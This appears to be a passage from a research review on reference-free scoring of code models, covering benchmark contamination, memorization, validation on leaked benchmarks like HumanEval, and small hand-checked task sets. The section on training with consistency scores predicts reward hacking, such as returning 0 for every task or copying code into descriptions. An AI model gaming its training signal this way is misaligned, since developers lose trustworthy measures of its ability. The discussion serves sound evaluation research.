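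Researchers who test rare programming languages still mostly translate old benchmarks. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) describes translations of existing problems into Gleam and MoonBit, two young languages, and an effort to have the translations checked by the languages' creators, of whom there are very few.

### New and private code instead of a secret test set

A fixed benchmark is useful only as long as its problems stay out of training data. A method that runs on any code avoids contamination because the evaluator can choose new code every time. For example, a team could compare this month's models on functions that a project added last week, publish the results, and use other functions next month, so it wouldn't matter if the old ones leaked.

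Companies' private code is another source, and Savenkov argues that it is unlikely to be in public training data. Real-SWE shows that such code can support a benchmark, although it uses ordinary hidden checks rather than a reference-free score. Specific Labs reports that Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol last with 16.2%. The benchmark has only ten tasks, each run eight times per model, so results on another ten could be quite different.

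With RTC, reducing contamination can mean more labour writing tests. Popular open-source projects have the tests that RTC needs, but their code is public. Private code is more likely to be new to the model, but nearly three-quarters of the repositories in Savenkov's catalogue have no tests.

Private code can also end up in training data. The companies in that catalogue receive a royalty per line when someone licenses their code, and Savenkov has already trained a small model on part of it. A company that tests models through an outside provider has to trust the provider not to keep its code for training.

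A new programming language offers some of the same protection against contamination. *CangjieBench* (2026) uses Cangjie, released in 2024, because models have seen little of it. Languages such as Lua and R, which researchers often call low-resource, are older and appear in many training sets.

### Code that the model has already seen

All 58 projects that Allamanis and colleagues scored with RTC are open source, and a model that has memorised a function can rebuild it from a poor description without understanding the code. In the more-itertools example, the name `unique_in_window` and the surrounding lines are enough to identify the library, so a model that had memorised the file would need no description.

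The forward lift corrects for code that a model can recall with an empty description, but not for code that it recalls only when the description mentions a distinctive variable. In that case the empty description fails and the real one succeeds, so the lift is positive even though the model recalled the code instead of working it out from the description.

Memory affects incoherence differently. Ten programs recalled from the same source are nearly identical, so they agree. If the remembered answer is right, the model gets full credit for a task it may not be able to solve. If the task has changed since the model learned it, all ten programs can be wrong in the same way, much as Kimi K3.1 kept following a Terminal-Bench rule that no longer applied.

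There is some evidence that models remember code from repositories as well as benchmark answers. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4.5 quoted lines from Astropy word for word. In Savenkov's training run, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, was 0.59 on the training code and 0.86 on code from repositories it hadn't seen. These losses are equivalent to choosing among 1.8 and 2.4 equally likely tokens, respectively. The two sets of code also differ in content, so familiarity may not explain the whole gap.

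A more precise test of contamination compares a model's scores on code from before and after its training cutoff. Jain and colleagues found that scores dropped sharply on contest problems published after the cutoff. For whole repositories, the SWE-bench-Live study found only a small advantage on familiar projects. All of its tasks were recent, so that result concerns familiarity with a project, not memory of a fix.

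Nobody seems to have made the before-and-after comparison for round trips or incoherence, so the size of the effect on either score is unknown. For RTC, an evaluator could easily do this by sampling regions that the same projects added before and after the cutoff and matching them for length. With scores around 35%, the difference would have a margin of about 13 points either way with 100 regions on each side, and about 4 points with 1,000.

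Scores could also drop on newer code because it uses newer libraries, so the evaluator should include models with different training cutoffs. If each model's score drops at its own cutoff, memorization is the likely cause.

The evaluator can also alter a familiar function, for instance so that `unique_in_window` returns only the items that *have* appeared recently, and run the changed version to get new expected outputs. A model that reproduces the original is probably relying on memory. It might also be falling back on typical code, as in the accidental bug repairs that Vallecillos Ruiz and colleagues observed, so the evaluator should make similar changes to private functions for comparison.

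### Validation on a leaked benchmark

The main evidence for RTC and incoherence is that they rank models much as ordinary tests do, and both teams established this partly on HumanEval. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that two recent base models could write out most of HumanEval. The validation studies used older models, and nobody has measured how much of HumanEval those models had memorised.

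Leaked problems would inflate the correlation between the scores. A model that has memorised a problem passes its tests, rebuilds the solution after a round trip, and writes ten programs that agree. All three scores rise together, so part of the correlation may reflect only how much each model has memorised.

Some of the evidence is less exposed to contamination. RTC also matched pass@1 on ARCADE, where more than half the problems were new in 2022, and the hardware results support RTC in another domain, though on public designs. Wang and colleagues checked for contamination by rewording the specifications, and GPT-5.4's score fell by only 1.3 points. That check covers only the ordinary tasks, and about 90% of the designs they collected for round trips come from four public datasets of hardware code, which developers of Verilog models can easily train on.

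Incoherence has not been checked in a similar way outside HumanEval and MBPP. Its validation also started from the benchmarks' own test inputs, which a new domain wouldn't have. Valentin and colleagues chose these inputs because a model's programs might do better on inputs that the same model had written. An evaluator without existing test inputs would face that risk. Judges have also been tested on these benchmarks. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), for instance, tested three judges on HumanEval, MBPP and a set of small buggy programs.

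A cleaner validation would use tasks that appeared after the newest model's training cutoff and already have specifications, reference solutions and good tests. Researchers could validate incoherence on new contest problems. For RTC, they could take newly added functions that have both tests and a programmer's description, then score the code each model writes from that description and from its own.

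The study should also cover several domains and more models. With 30 models, a correlation of 0.95 would have a 95% interval of about 0.90 to 0.98, compared with 0.75 to 0.99 for the seven models in the RTC study. For someone choosing between two good models, it would be more useful to know how often the reference-free score and the tests rank two close models in the same order.

### Training a model on a consistency score

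Scores that need no references are attractive as training signals because developers can compute them on unlimited code. Incoherence alone would be a terrible training signal, because training would reward any habit that makes programs alike, such as answering every task with a function that returns 0.

RTC is harder to cheat, since the rebuilt code has to pass real tests. But Allamanis and colleagues warn that training could teach the model to copy the code into the description. Limits on the description don't fully prevent this. Wang and colleagues use a script to reject hardware code in descriptions and cap their length, but in one experiment they allowed descriptions written as Python programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rebuilt 52.1% of the modules from these, compared with 17.1% from English descriptions half as long as the code. Part of the gain comes from the extra length. Still, a Python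 program can reproduce a circuit's logic almost line by line, and training would probably push a model towards whichever permitted form is closest to copying.

No published experiment seems to have trained a code model directly on either score, so these are predictions. The nearest case is CodeV-R1, whose developers used round trips to prepare its training data. It rebuilt only 1.6% of modules on the hardware benchmark, so preparing the data with round trips did not teach the model to complete them reliably.

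Developers could reduce the incentive to copy code into the descriptions by training only the step that rebuilds the code and using a separate, fixed model to write the descriptions. This amounts to ordinary training against tests with model-written specifications, and any error in a description becomes an error in the task.

### A small set checked by hand

An evaluator using one of these scores still needs some tasks with trustworthy answers to check whether the score measures what it seems to. Fifty would have been enough to catch the problem with the Verilog specialists. At the rates in the table above, CodeV-R1 would solve about 23 of 50 hand-checked tasks and Llama 3.3 about 10, whereas Llama 3.3 ranks higher after a round trip. By the earlier estimate, 50 tasks take about 250 hours, which reduces the saving but keeps the total well below 665 hours.

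A set of 50 tasks is too small to rank similar models, since a score of 50% has a margin of 14 points either way. For incoherence, the tasks should also be hard, because the share of errors it detects varies widely between models, and an evaluator can measure that share only on tasks where a model makes mistakes. If a model fails 10 of the 50 tasks, the margin on this detection rate is about 30 points.

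The set also needs new checks as models improve. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) evaluates mathematical statements in Lean by requiring two model judges to agree that each statement is faithful to the English original. For an agent built on older models, 87.2% of the statements were well formed and the judges accepted 57.7%. Human reviewers found real errors in about four in five of the rejected statements.

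The judge GPT-5.2 then graded two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 54 well-formed statements it rejected, only 4 were real errors. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewers behind this count, so it was partly checking its own work. Even so, a correction based on the older results would have treated most of the 54 rejections as the newer models' mistakes.
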